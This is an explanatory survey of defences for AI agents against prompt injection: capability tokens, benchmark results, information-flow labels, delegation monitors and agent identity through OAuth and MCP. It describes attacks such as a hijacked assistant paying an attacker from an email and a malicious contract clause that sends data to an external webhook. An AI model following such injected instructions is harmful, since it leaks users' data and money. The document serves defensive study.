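| Trust | At least 0.8 | An agent with recent refusals cannot send money |
| Prerequisite | `get_balance` | The agent must already hold a valid token for reading the balance |
| Lifetime | 30 seconds | The token soon expires |
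| Budget | 1 | The token works for one call |
| Forbidden combination | The group `financial_write` | The agent cannot also hold capabilities that conflict with this group |
| Argument provenance | The recipient | The recipient must appear in a trusted source |

The intent check is weak on its own, because a hijacked model can declare that it is paying a bill. It mainly stops the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for. The budget limits only the number of calls, and AgentCap's policy language has no setting for a maximum amount, so these rules would allow a payment of any size to the right person. A developer could reduce that risk by requiring the amount to come from a trusted source as well.

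The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After three refusals the score is 0.274, and AgentCap withdraws all of the agent's capabilities. This limits how long an attacker can probe for weaknesses, but it also lets an attacker disrupt the agent. With these settings, a single refusal blocks `send_money` until 79 normal outcomes have followed. An email that provokes one forbidden call could therefore stop Ana's payments.

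Forbidden combinations stop an agent from holding two capabilities that are dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending messages outside the company. These rules can conflict with prerequisites. AgentCap includes a tool that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, the tool found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a capability that another excluded.

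Checking argument provenance would have saved Ana's €40. The developer labels Ana's own request as trusted and the text of incoming email as untrusted. AgentCap records the values that arrive from each source and rejects a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted sources. If Ana's request included the Lisbon account number, AgentCap would allow a payment to that account even if an email repeated the number. It would refuse a payment to the attacker's account, because that number would appear only in the email. According to Zhou and Zhang, a system called ToolFence also checks where sensitive arguments come from. Information-flow systems such as CaMeL go further and restrict how data moves through the whole task.

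AgentCap also blocks a legitimate payment when the only copy of the correct account number is in an email. Labelling email as trusted would allow that payment, but it would also allow the attacker's.

An agent can also delegate a token to another agent in the same session. The attenuation rule applies, except that the action and resource must stay the same. In small scripted tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Each type of check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so most of the work is writing the policy and labelling the sources.

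### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Most tests of such systems use standard sets of tasks and attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office, Slack, travel and banking applications, with 97 user tasks such as paying a bill from a file. It hides an attacker's instruction in data that the agent reads during the task, such as an email or a web page. It judges the results with ordinary code rather than a language model, because the injected text might fool the judging model too. The code examines the state of the applications to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

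AgentDojo also tested a defence that limits which tools the model can use. The model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, and it loses access to the rest. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% with GPT-4o. The defence works well when the user's task only requires reading and the attack requires sending or paying. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, so only a check on the tool calls' arguments could help.

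*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to produce 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions would cause direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and 32 would steal private data. InjecAgent is simpler than AgentDojo because it assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, gives the agent a response containing the attack, and checks what the agent does next. A data theft counts only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker.

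### How well AgentCap worked

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran both benchmarks with and without AgentCap, using 949 attacked cases from a later version of AgentDojo. The table's last column shows the drop in the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
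| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the number of completed tasks by three out of 97 with GPT-4o and by seven with GPT-5.4. It refused some legitimate calls because a prerequisite was missing, two capabilities conflicted or a protected value had no trusted source. The agent received the reason for each refusal and could try another way.

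Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. The rest changed a protected argument using a false value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Better policies could close the last two gaps. The GPT-5.4 runs tested the same kind of enforcement and probably had the same two gaps, so the zeros partly reflect which calls that model happened to attempt.

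Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few tasks may be chance. The attacks were standard and written without knowledge of AgentCap. An attacker who knew the policy could target its unprotected arguments. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tests of such adaptive attackers to future work.

They also ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but the agent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 78.35% with AgentCap. When the agent was under attack, those figures fell to 59.64% and 74.88%. Progent's generated rules often limited arguments to values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

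The comparison favours AgentCap in one respect, because its developers wrote the policies by hand after reading the descriptions of the user tasks, while Progent had to produce its rules as the agent worked. AgentCap's developers did fix their policies before the tests. Shi and colleagues had reported a better result for Progent. When every proposed rule change was approved automatically, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss on ordinary tasks. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. Part of the difference between the two evaluations may come from two travel attacks that promote a legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues excluded these because they considered them beyond what permissions can prevent, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored two travel attacks that Progent's software had disabled.

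### Do the rules block legitimate work?

A common objection to rules of this kind is that real tasks develop in ways nobody foresaw. AgentDojo does little to test that objection, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan midway, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 harder tasks, which take about seven steps on average and give the agent about 33 tools. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first.

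Progent stopped agents from completing many of these tasks even when there was no attack. With GPT-4o, the share completed fell from 53.33% to 6.67%, or from 32 tasks to four, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 51.67% to 25%. The attack success rate with GPT-4o also fell, from 37.8% to 1.69%, but attacks are less likely to succeed when the agent can do very little. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to choose the right permissions among so many tools, and that its mistakes built up until it blocked almost every useful tool. They had also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so an agent could not recover from a wrong refusal by asking the user.

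*LivePI* (2026) reports the opposite result with a few hand-written rules. Its defence combined built-in policies with seven custom rules for risks such as access to cryptocurrency wallets and firewall settings. With this defence in place, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. Over 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls, of which the defence reviewed eight and blocked one. But ordinary tasks may seldom involve wallets or firewalls, so the rules may have had few chances to interfere.

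The objection is therefore strongest against rules that try to predict every step of an open-ended task, especially when a model writes them, and much weaker against rules for a few dangerous actions. AgentCap falls somewhere between the two. Its losses on AgentDojo were small, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did not test it on AgentDyn, so that result is weak evidence about tasks like AgentDyn's. For Ana's trip, strict rules for payments and looser ones for reading and searching would be a reasonable compromise, though the looser rules would not protect her if the assistant could send what it had read to someone else.

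## Controlling where data may go

Permission to read data doesn't determine where the data may go afterwards. To choose a flight, Ana's assistant has to read her calendar, which also lists a medical appointment. It also has to message the person in Lisbon about the poster. If an email tricks it into putting the appointment in that message, neither access rule prevents this, because one allows it to read the calendar and the other allows it to message that person.

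A sink is any place that can receive data, such as an email address, a web endpoint or a shared memory. Even an ordinary request for a web page can leak data, because whoever runs the site sees the full web address, which can include text from Ana's calendar. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLOWSH* that a fixed list of permitted sites is therefore either insecure or too restrictive. Fetching a public page is harmless unless the address contains something confidential, so the system has to know what data each request carries.

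### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along when a program copies or combines the data, and checks them before the data leaves. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind it in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI agents, using two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. An integrity label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have written it, and as trusted otherwise.

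Combined data gets the stricter label. If Ana and her partner may read her calendar, and Ana and the travel site may read her booking, then only Ana may read a summary of both:

```
{Ana, partner} ∩ {Ana, travel site} = {Ana}
```

Likewise, a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Two rules then cover most tool calls:

- **Permitted flow:** a call may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.
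- **Trusted action:** a call may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.

The permitted-flow rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. A hijacked assistant can send the calendar only to people who are already allowed to read it. The trusted-action rule stops a stranger's email from triggering a payment.

Ana will sometimes want to send data to someone who is not on the list, for example when she asks the assistant to forward her itinerary to a hotel. Releasing data beyond its label is called declassification. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data if the call passes either the trusted-action rule or the permitted-flow rule. Ana's direct request passes the trusted-action rule, but a request that follows from a stranger's email has to pass the permitted-flow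 rule. This is a form of robust declassification, in which an attacker cannot cause the release.

The main practical difficulty is label creep, in which labels grow stricter until the agent can do almost nothing. Any text a language model has read might influence its next output, so once the assistant opens one email from a stranger, everything it produces afterwards counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. When they added labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on Slack tasks.

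Label creep also spreads between agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and layouts. The loss of usefulness correlated with how the agents were connected, with rank correlations as strong as 0.96, and also depended on which agents had which tools. Better layouts therefore help, but Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need ways to declassify data.

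### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits label creep by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the task. It builds on a design with two language models that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads Ana's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
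2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

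The CaMeL paper calls the tags capabilities. They travel with data and record what may happen to it, unlike the capability tokens described earlier, which an agent presents to gain access.

A plan for Ana's poster might look like this in simplified form:

```
mail    = read_email(sender = "poster shop")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the pickup address", mail)
send_message("Lisbon contact", address)
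```

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a payment to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the email. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false address or some other text from the email. The tags limit where that text can go. If only Ana and the shop may read the email, a strict policy would block sending any part of it to the Lisbon contact. It would also block the legitimate message unless it made an exception for messages Ana had asked for.

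False data is a more promising way to attack CaMeL than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal data tracking. None succeeded in its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as when untrusted data determines which branch of a plan runs. The researchers had added policies to cover the agent's final answer, and they caution that writing complete policies is much harder in real deployments.

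Two papers found that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's standard attacks but fails more than half of the ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.4%, with 40.4% of ordinary tasks completed. Both papers present competing defences, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the test, so a well-tuned version might do better.

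Part of the reason is that the planner has to anticipate what the data might contain. If Ana writes "do whatever the organiser's email asks", the planner cannot know which tools the plan needs. The problem grows when an agent operates a desktop computer. In one adaptation described in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. For CaMeL extended to a team of agents, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a substantial loss from protecting each agent separately and generally a smaller further loss from protecting the team as a whole.

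A written plan makes it possible to find some problems early. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. If a path through it would, for example, send money to a recipient taken from untrusted text, their software describes that path to the privileged model, which can then repair the plan.

### Letting the planner see more

Fides, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, gives the planner more freedom. It hides data in a variable only if reading the data would make the label on the planner's context stricter. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or read it and be subject to tighter limits on what it may do next. It can also query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for instance by asking whether an email contains a meeting request and allowing only yes or no. An attacker could make that answer wrong, but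 a single bit cannot contain an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the planner see it.

With GPT-4o and policy checks, Fides completed between 41% and 59% of ordinary tasks, depending on the AgentDojo application. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real breach. In newer tests by Kolluri and colleagues using OpenAI's o3-mini, every agent needed a person's approval for any action it could not show to be safe. Fides completed 50.1% of tasks without approval, compared with 24.3% for an agent without labels, which needed approval for every consequential action. Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planner has access to the labels and policies, completed 59.1%.

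Fides tracks the data an agent sends but not what outsiders can infer from its choices. If the agent visits a clinic's website only when the calendar shows a medical appointment, the visit reveals the appointment. Preventing this would require blocking almost every visible action once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

RTBAS (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with label creep by estimating which parts of the conversation matter for the next step. It hides parts with stricter labels than that step needs, and it asks the user to confirm any call that would still break the policy. Either a second language model or a small trained classifier makes the estimate. A wrong estimate can hide something the agent needs or cause an unnecessary confirmation request, but it cannot leak the hidden text, because the agent's model never receives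 it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it completed almost as many tasks as an undefended agent, losing less than 1% with the second model and 3% with the classifier. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the losses, because the test refused every call that would normally have gone to the user. RTBAS also used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on banking tasks. One possible injection went untracked because it was in text labelled as the user's own. Every system of this kind has that weakness, because its guarantees depend on correct labels.

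The systems described so far rely on tools whose effects are known in advance. An agent with a command line can run any program, and nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. FLOWSH therefore runs each command in a sandbox, records which files it reads, and checks every outgoing request against the labels of everything the command has read so far. It also stores labels with files, so saved secrets are still treated as secret when they are read later. Kim and colleagues tested it on 19 attacks, and none succeeded, even when the attacker controlled all of the model's output after the injection. On 17 office-style tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not show to be safe, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks.

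### DelegateGuard

Labels control where data may go, but they don't record who has authority to move it. If Ana cancels the hotel search, a sub-agent that is still running could send her travel dates to a hotel, because the labels still permit it. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with capabilities to cover such cases.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract. This agent, the orchestrator, hands the formatting to a second agent, the worker. Each holds a grant with seven parts:

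| Part of the grant | What it sets | The worker's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may use the grant | The worker |
| Purpose | The task it serves | Formatting the contract summary |
| Labels | Which data the holder may handle | Confidential contract text |
| Operations | What the holder may do | Transform and transmit |
| Sinks | Where data may go | The reply to the user |
| Depth | How many further delegations may follow | Less than the orchestrator's |
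| Revocation state | Whether the grant is still in force | Active |

A reference monitor outside the model allows an action only if it passes all six parts of the authorisation test:

1. The agent proposing the action holds the grant.
2. The action's purpose is the grant's purpose or part of it.
3. The grant includes the operation.
4. The grant includes every label on the data.
5. The grant includes the sink.
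6. The grant and all the grants above it in the chain are still active.

The contract contains a malicious clause telling the agent to send all restrictive covenants to `external.webhook`, a web address outside the task. If the worker obeys, the action fails the fifth check, but the worker can still return the formatted summary to the user. The worker also cannot create another agent with access to the webhook, because the attenuation rule applies to all of a grant's limits, including its sinks.

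The monitor doesn't interpret the contract or the user's request. A trusted component called an adapter creates the root grant, and in the prototype it does so using templates. The software that connects to each data source is supposed to label the data.

### Testing DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong and colleagues created 45 attack cases by combining five office workflows, three places to hide an instruction and three kinds of violation. The violations were sending data outside the task, giving a new agent too much authority, and acting after revocation. Each case had a harmless counterpart, so a monitor could not score well by blocking everything. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 violations and allowed all 45 harmless actions. This mainly confirms that the software enforces its own rules, because each violation was designed to break one of them.

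The rules are necessary because models can propose the attacker's action. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, did so in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively. The monitor blocked every one of these actions.

A more realistic test let agents exchange messages over several turns, learn why the monitor had refused an action, and try again. It consisted of 90 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, half of them under attack. Of the 45 attacked runs, 38 leaked data without DelegateGuard and nine leaked data with it. The agents also completed all 45 harmless runs with DelegateGuard on. In one email task, the model retried the forbidden webhook right after a refusal, and the monitor blocked it again.

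All nine leaks occurred in the code-review workflow, where an agent handles details of an unpublished security flaw and posts a review comment that outsiders can read. The agent could put those details in the comment because the comment was a permitted destination for data.

The team then designed 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority the agent already had. For example, an agent could pass a secret through shared memory or declare that its data had no labels. They compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives:

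| Defence | Attacks that leaked data, out of 26 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 18 | 0 |
| Static list of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Label checks alone | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor that looks for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

By this measure, DelegateGuard does no better than a simple list. But the list allowed ten other violations, and DelegateGuard blocked them all. In five, a worker sent data after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, a worker sent the wrong data to a permitted sink.

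The protection against sending the wrong data depends on accurate labels. In the prototype, the worker declares the labels on the data it moves, and an action with no declared labels passes the fourth check automatically. CaMeL is stronger on this point because its interpreter attaches the labels. The comparison used a simplified stand-in for label checks, so its results don't show how DelegateGuard would compare with Fides or RTBAS.

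Most of the model tests used models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. A supporting check with models of up to 72 billion parameters found leak rates between 0.11 and 0.20, again only through the code-review comment. Four of the five workflows came from templates. The fifth used real emails from the Enron corpus, but their realism made little difference because the monitor never reads message text. The tests are good evidence of what the monitor enforces, but they only weakly indicate how often agents would leak data in practice.

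### Secrets in permitted messages

The code-review leaks follow from a general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues state as Proposition 1. If a monitor ignores the content and volume of messages, it cannot stop secrets from leaving through a permitted sink that outsiders can read. The proof compares two messages:

1. Take a harmless review comment that the monitor allows.
2. Replace its text with the secret, but keep the same sender, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants.
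3. The monitor bases its decision only on the things that stayed the same, so it allows this comment too.
4. Anyone who can read the comment now has the secret.

The same argument covers volume, because the replacement could be one sentence or an entire file.

The second step assumes that both messages carry the same labels. If accurate labels separated the security flaw from the rest of the review, a monitor could block the flaw and allow the rest. But a useful comment may have to discuss the flaw, and a single label on a whole document cannot separate harmless details from dangerous ones.

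The proposition held up when the researchers added three more workflows with publicly visible sinks. In those workflows, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data past DelegateGuard, but none did when the researchers treated every legitimate sink as private.

One remedy is to inspect what the agent sends. The output monitor in these tests blocked any message that contained the secret. Across complete workflows, it reduced the leak rate to zero, but the agents completed only 20% of the harmless tasks. It even stopped them from giving users their own information, because it did not check whether the recipient was allowed to have it. A better design would inspect only messages to sinks that outsiders can read and use capabilities to control the rest. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend this combination but have not yet tested it.

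### Deciding what to release

Inspection doesn't determine when to declassify something. Release is safest when it is narrow. In Zhang's runtime, each release lets one agent send one payload to one sink, once. In a code review, for example, a person could approve the exact text of a comment, and any change would require a new approval. Even this doesn't control what the recipient does with the text.

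Approving every message takes time, so some designs let a language model decide. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a separate model that receives only the protected records and the proposed output. The model approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. Because it never receives the conversation, an attacker has fewer ways to influence it. But the output may still contain the attacker's words, and the model can make mistakes.

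Prudentia asks the user about individual calls. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let it request general declassification, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. It does allow endorsement, the equivalent for trust, in which the user marks untrusted data as trusted. If Ana endorses an email containing ten tasks, the assistant can carry them all out after one question instead of ten. The risk is that the email contains an eleventh task that she overlooks, and the assistant carries that out too.

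### When the grant is wrong

DelegateGuard enforces whatever root grant it receives, even one written carelessly. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by keeping the monitor the same and changing only the grants and labels. With the narrowest workable grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one external webhook that the task did not need, 30 succeeded, and the monitor blocked only the 15 that relied on a revoked grant.

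Other mistakes were less dangerous. Leaving out the permission to transmit blocked all the harmless actions, which a user would soon notice. Allowing extra labels or deeper delegation had no effect in these tests, because the data still had nowhere harmful to go. Removing the labels caused no leaks on its own, but combined with the unnecessary webhook, it again let 30 attacks succeed.

The list of sinks therefore deserves the closest review. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend never sending unlabelled data to an external sink by default, and having a user or an organisation's rule confirm each new external sink before it is added to a grant. Software can help with the review. For example, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe AgentCap's policy checker, which reports when an agent could have access to sensitive data and an external communication channel at the same time.

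## How a platform recognises an agent and the person behind it

The checks described so far run alongside Ana's assistant, and whoever operates the assistant controls them. The travel site has no access to these checks. It receives requests over the internet and has to determine what each one may do. If Ana has given the assistant her password, its requests come from a session that Ana appears to have logged into herself. Very fast clicks may suggest that software is in control, but they don't prove it.

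Sharing a login gives both Ana and the site less control over her assistant. The site might want to let agents book flights but allow only Ana to change the account's email address, and it can't apply that rule if it can't tell the two apart. If the assistant misbehaves, the site can't block it without blocking Ana too, and Ana can shut it out only by changing her password. If Ana disputes an €800 ticket, neither side can show whether the buyer was Ana, her assistant or a thief who took the password from the assistant. *Back to the Future*, published by the US standards agency NIST in August 2026, reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials.

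Failing to recognise an agent can also cause harm when there is no attacker or dispute. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and provides the full patient record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had identified the agent as text-only, it could have asked for a person to watch the video.

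Many sites try to manage automated visitors by the name a program sends with each web request, for instance by banning "GPTBot". This works only on programs that send their real name. An assistant that operates Ana's ordinary browser sends the browser's name, so a ban on the assistant's name doesn't block it.

### Granting access through OAuth

OAuth began as a remedy for password sharing. Suppose the assistant needs to read Ana's calendar, which she keeps with an online provider:

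1. The assistant's software opens Ana's browser at the provider's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The request includes a client ID (the name under which the provider knows the software), the scope `calendar.read` and an address to return to.
2. Ana logs in on the provider's own page, so the assistant never sees her password. The page shows which software is asking and what it wants, and she approves.
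3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the assistant's software with a short one-time code.
4. The software contacts the authorisation server directly and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The software attaches the token to each request for calendar entries, and the calendar service checks it.

The one-time code keeps the access token out of the browser, but a thief could copy the code and try to exchange it for the token first. An addition called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this. The software generates a random secret, sends its hash in step 1 and sends the secret itself in step 4. The authorisation server issues the token only if the secret matches the hash.

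Ana can now cancel the assistant's access on the provider's website without changing her password. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user is away. The authorisation server can therefore also issue a refresh token, which the software uses to obtain new access tokens. This suits an assistant that works overnight, but it can also leave the assistant with access to the calendar long after the Lisbon trip, unless the provider limits the refresh token or Ana remembers to cancel it.

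OpenID Connect adds a login function to OAuth. A service called an OpenID Provider checks who Ana is and issues an ID token, a signed statement that identifies her. People often confuse ID tokens with access tokens, which give their holder permission to do certain things.

An OAuth provider can identify the client software making a request, which is an improvement on a shared password. But a client ID usually belongs to a product, so the assistants of a million customers may all use the same one. The ID also doesn't show whether the software is an agent, so a calendar app that copies entries once an hour looks the same to the provider as a language model that chooses what to read next.

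### Naming both parties in the token

The OAuth standard RFC 8693, published in 2020, distinguishes impersonation from delegation by the fields in a token. These are two simplified tokens for the travel site:

```
Impersonation                 Delegation

issuer:  travel site          issuer:  travel site
sub:     ana-4821             sub:     ana-4821
                              act:     { sub: assistant-77 }
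scope:   flights:book         scope:   flights:book
expires: 10 June, 09:00       expires: 10 June, 09:00
```

The `sub` field (for "subject") names the person whose authority the request uses. The `act` field (for "actor") names the party using that authority. With the first token, the site treats the assistant as Ana. With the second, it can refuse to change the email address when a request includes an `act` field, and it can log that assistant-77 bought the ticket for ana-4821. It can also suspend assistant-77 without affecting Ana's account. If the assistant passes the job to another agent, one `act` field can contain another.

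The `act` field is only as reliable as the server that fills it in. Before writing "assistant-77", the authorisation server has to check that the request comes from that assistant, for example by requiring a signature from the assistant's own key. Names are unique only within one issuer, so a site that accepts tokens from several issuers has to read the name and the issuer together. The field also doesn't limit access by itself, because a service that ignores `act` will treat the delegation token like the impersonation token.

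### Three tokens for one errand

South and colleagues want a service to be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person granted the permissions the agent is using. Their proposal extends OpenID Connect. Ana logs in to her OpenID Provider and registers her assistant there, which the company that sells the assistant could do for her in the background. She then issues a delegation token. A service that deals with the assistant can check three tokens:

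| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User ID token | The usual information about Ana from an everyday login |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the assistant, and optionally its documentation, abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits on what the assistant may do, and conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking revocation |

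Each reference can be a hash of the token it refers to. The travel site computes the hashes of the two ID tokens and compares them with those in the delegation token. An attacker who copied the delegation token therefore couldn't attach it to a different agent's ID. The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal, so the site can direct the agent to the right service. It can also include an address where the site can report what the agent did.

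The main difference from a token with `sub` and `act` is that Ana signs the delegation herself, instead of the authorisation server signing a statement that the assistant acts for her. A dishonest or careless server therefore can't invent a delegation, and Ana would find it harder to deny later that she made one. But she needs a signing key that her assistant can't use. Few people keep such a key, so her phone or a provider would probably hold it for her, and anyone who controlled the phone or the provider's system could sign in her name.

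The agent ID token could have helped in the telemedicine example by providing the portal with a description of the agent as text-only. But such descriptions are harder to verify than identities. A signature can show who described the agent, but not whether the agent resists prompt injection or keeps to its stated limits.

Agents also need to know whom they are dealing with. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that sends treatment details to an insurer's agent. If the insurer's agent can't verify where a claim came from, it could accept fraudulent claims from an impostor posing as the hospital, or reject genuine ones. Ana's assistant faces the same problem with a fake travel site, which could collect her passport number.

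### Agent, running copy, operator and user

"Assistant-77" could mean several things. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, asks which software, which instance of that software, which operator and which principal are involved in an interaction. For Ana's trip, the answers might be as follows:

| Identity | Ana's trip | Typical evidence | Why a platform might need it |
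|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | ID token | To know whose account and permissions apply |
| Agent | Her travel assistant | Client ID or agent ID token | To apply rules for agents and record what this one did |
| Running instance | The copy of the program working on her trip | Workload credential | To stop one compromised copy without stopping the rest |
| Operator | The company that runs the assistant | A web domain or certificate | To block a badly run service, or contact someone about it |

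The usual standard for identifying running instances of a program is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. When a program starts, it requests an identity from a local service. The service checks facts it can observe directly, such as which machine the program is running on and which software image it came from. It then issues a short-lived certificate or token containing the program's name, so developers don't have to store a permanent password with the program. NIST warns that agents' keys and tokens often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

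A SPIFFE credential contains nothing about Ana, and the same running program might serve hundreds of customers in an hour. Like a sender-constrained token, it remains valid if an email hijacks the model. The operator decides how precise the name in the credential is. If every copy of the assistant has the same name, a platform can't use it to single out a faulty copy.

Inside a company, one administrator can set up all four identities and decide how they relate. NIST considers SPIFFE and OAuth a good basis for that setting. Recognising agents is harder for consumer services, because they have little or no control over the identities of the agents that visit them. The travel site would have to decide which operators' certificates to trust, perhaps among thousands it has never dealt with. Payments are a partial exception, since card networks have themselves started to recognise shopping agents.

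### Connecting to a new server through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has to solve the problem of strangers directly, because it is meant to connect agents to tools from any provider. In MCP, the agent's software is the client and the tool provider runs a server. MCP's *Authorization*, in the revision of 28 July 2026, sets the rules for granting access, which build on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth. The project's working draft of the next revision keeps the same rules on all the points below.

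Suppose the travel site runs an MCP server, and Ana's assistant connects to it for the first time.

**Discovery.** The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a description of itself, usually with the scopes the request needs. This description names the authorisation server that issues tokens for the travel site. The client then fetches the authorisation server's description, which gives the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens, so nobody has to configure the connection by hand.

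**Registration.** The client also needs an ID that the authorisation server will accept. If the two have not arranged one in advance, the preferred method is for the client to use a web address as its ID. The authorisation server opens that address, reads a description of the client and checks that the description lists the return address for the one-time code. This ties the client to whoever controls the web domain. The ID identifies a product or its operator, but not the running copy or the model inside it.

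**Consent.** The client opens Ana's browser, where she logs in and approves the scopes. The rest follows the OAuth steps above, including PKCE. An agent that connects to many servers deals with many authorisation servers, and a malicious one might trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. The client therefore also records which authorisation server should reply, and it must reject a reply that names a different one.

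This check still has a gap. If an authorisation server hasn't announced that it includes its name in replies, the client accepts a reply without one. The specification only recommends including the name, but its maintainers expect a later revision to require it.

**Tokens for one server.** The client must name the MCP server it wants to use, both when it asks for Ana's approval and when it collects the token. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the assistant also connects to a malicious restaurant-booking server, that server receives a token that works only for restaurant bookings, so the travel site would reject it.

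An MCP server often depends on other services. To reserve a seat, the travel site's server may have to call the airline's system. It must use a separate token that the airline accepts rather than forward the assistant's token. If forwarding were normal, the airline would have to accept tokens meant for the travel site. Any other service that obtained such a token could then use it at the airline, and the airline's records wouldn't show which service had made the request.

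**Further scopes.** The assistant might start with `flights:search` and later need `flights:book`. The server then refuses the booking and lists the missing scope, and the client gets a new token from the authorisation server and retries. Under the specification, clients should give up after a few attempts. Servers should list together all the scopes an operation needs, because each extra round can interrupt Ana with another request, and people soon approve such requests without reading them.

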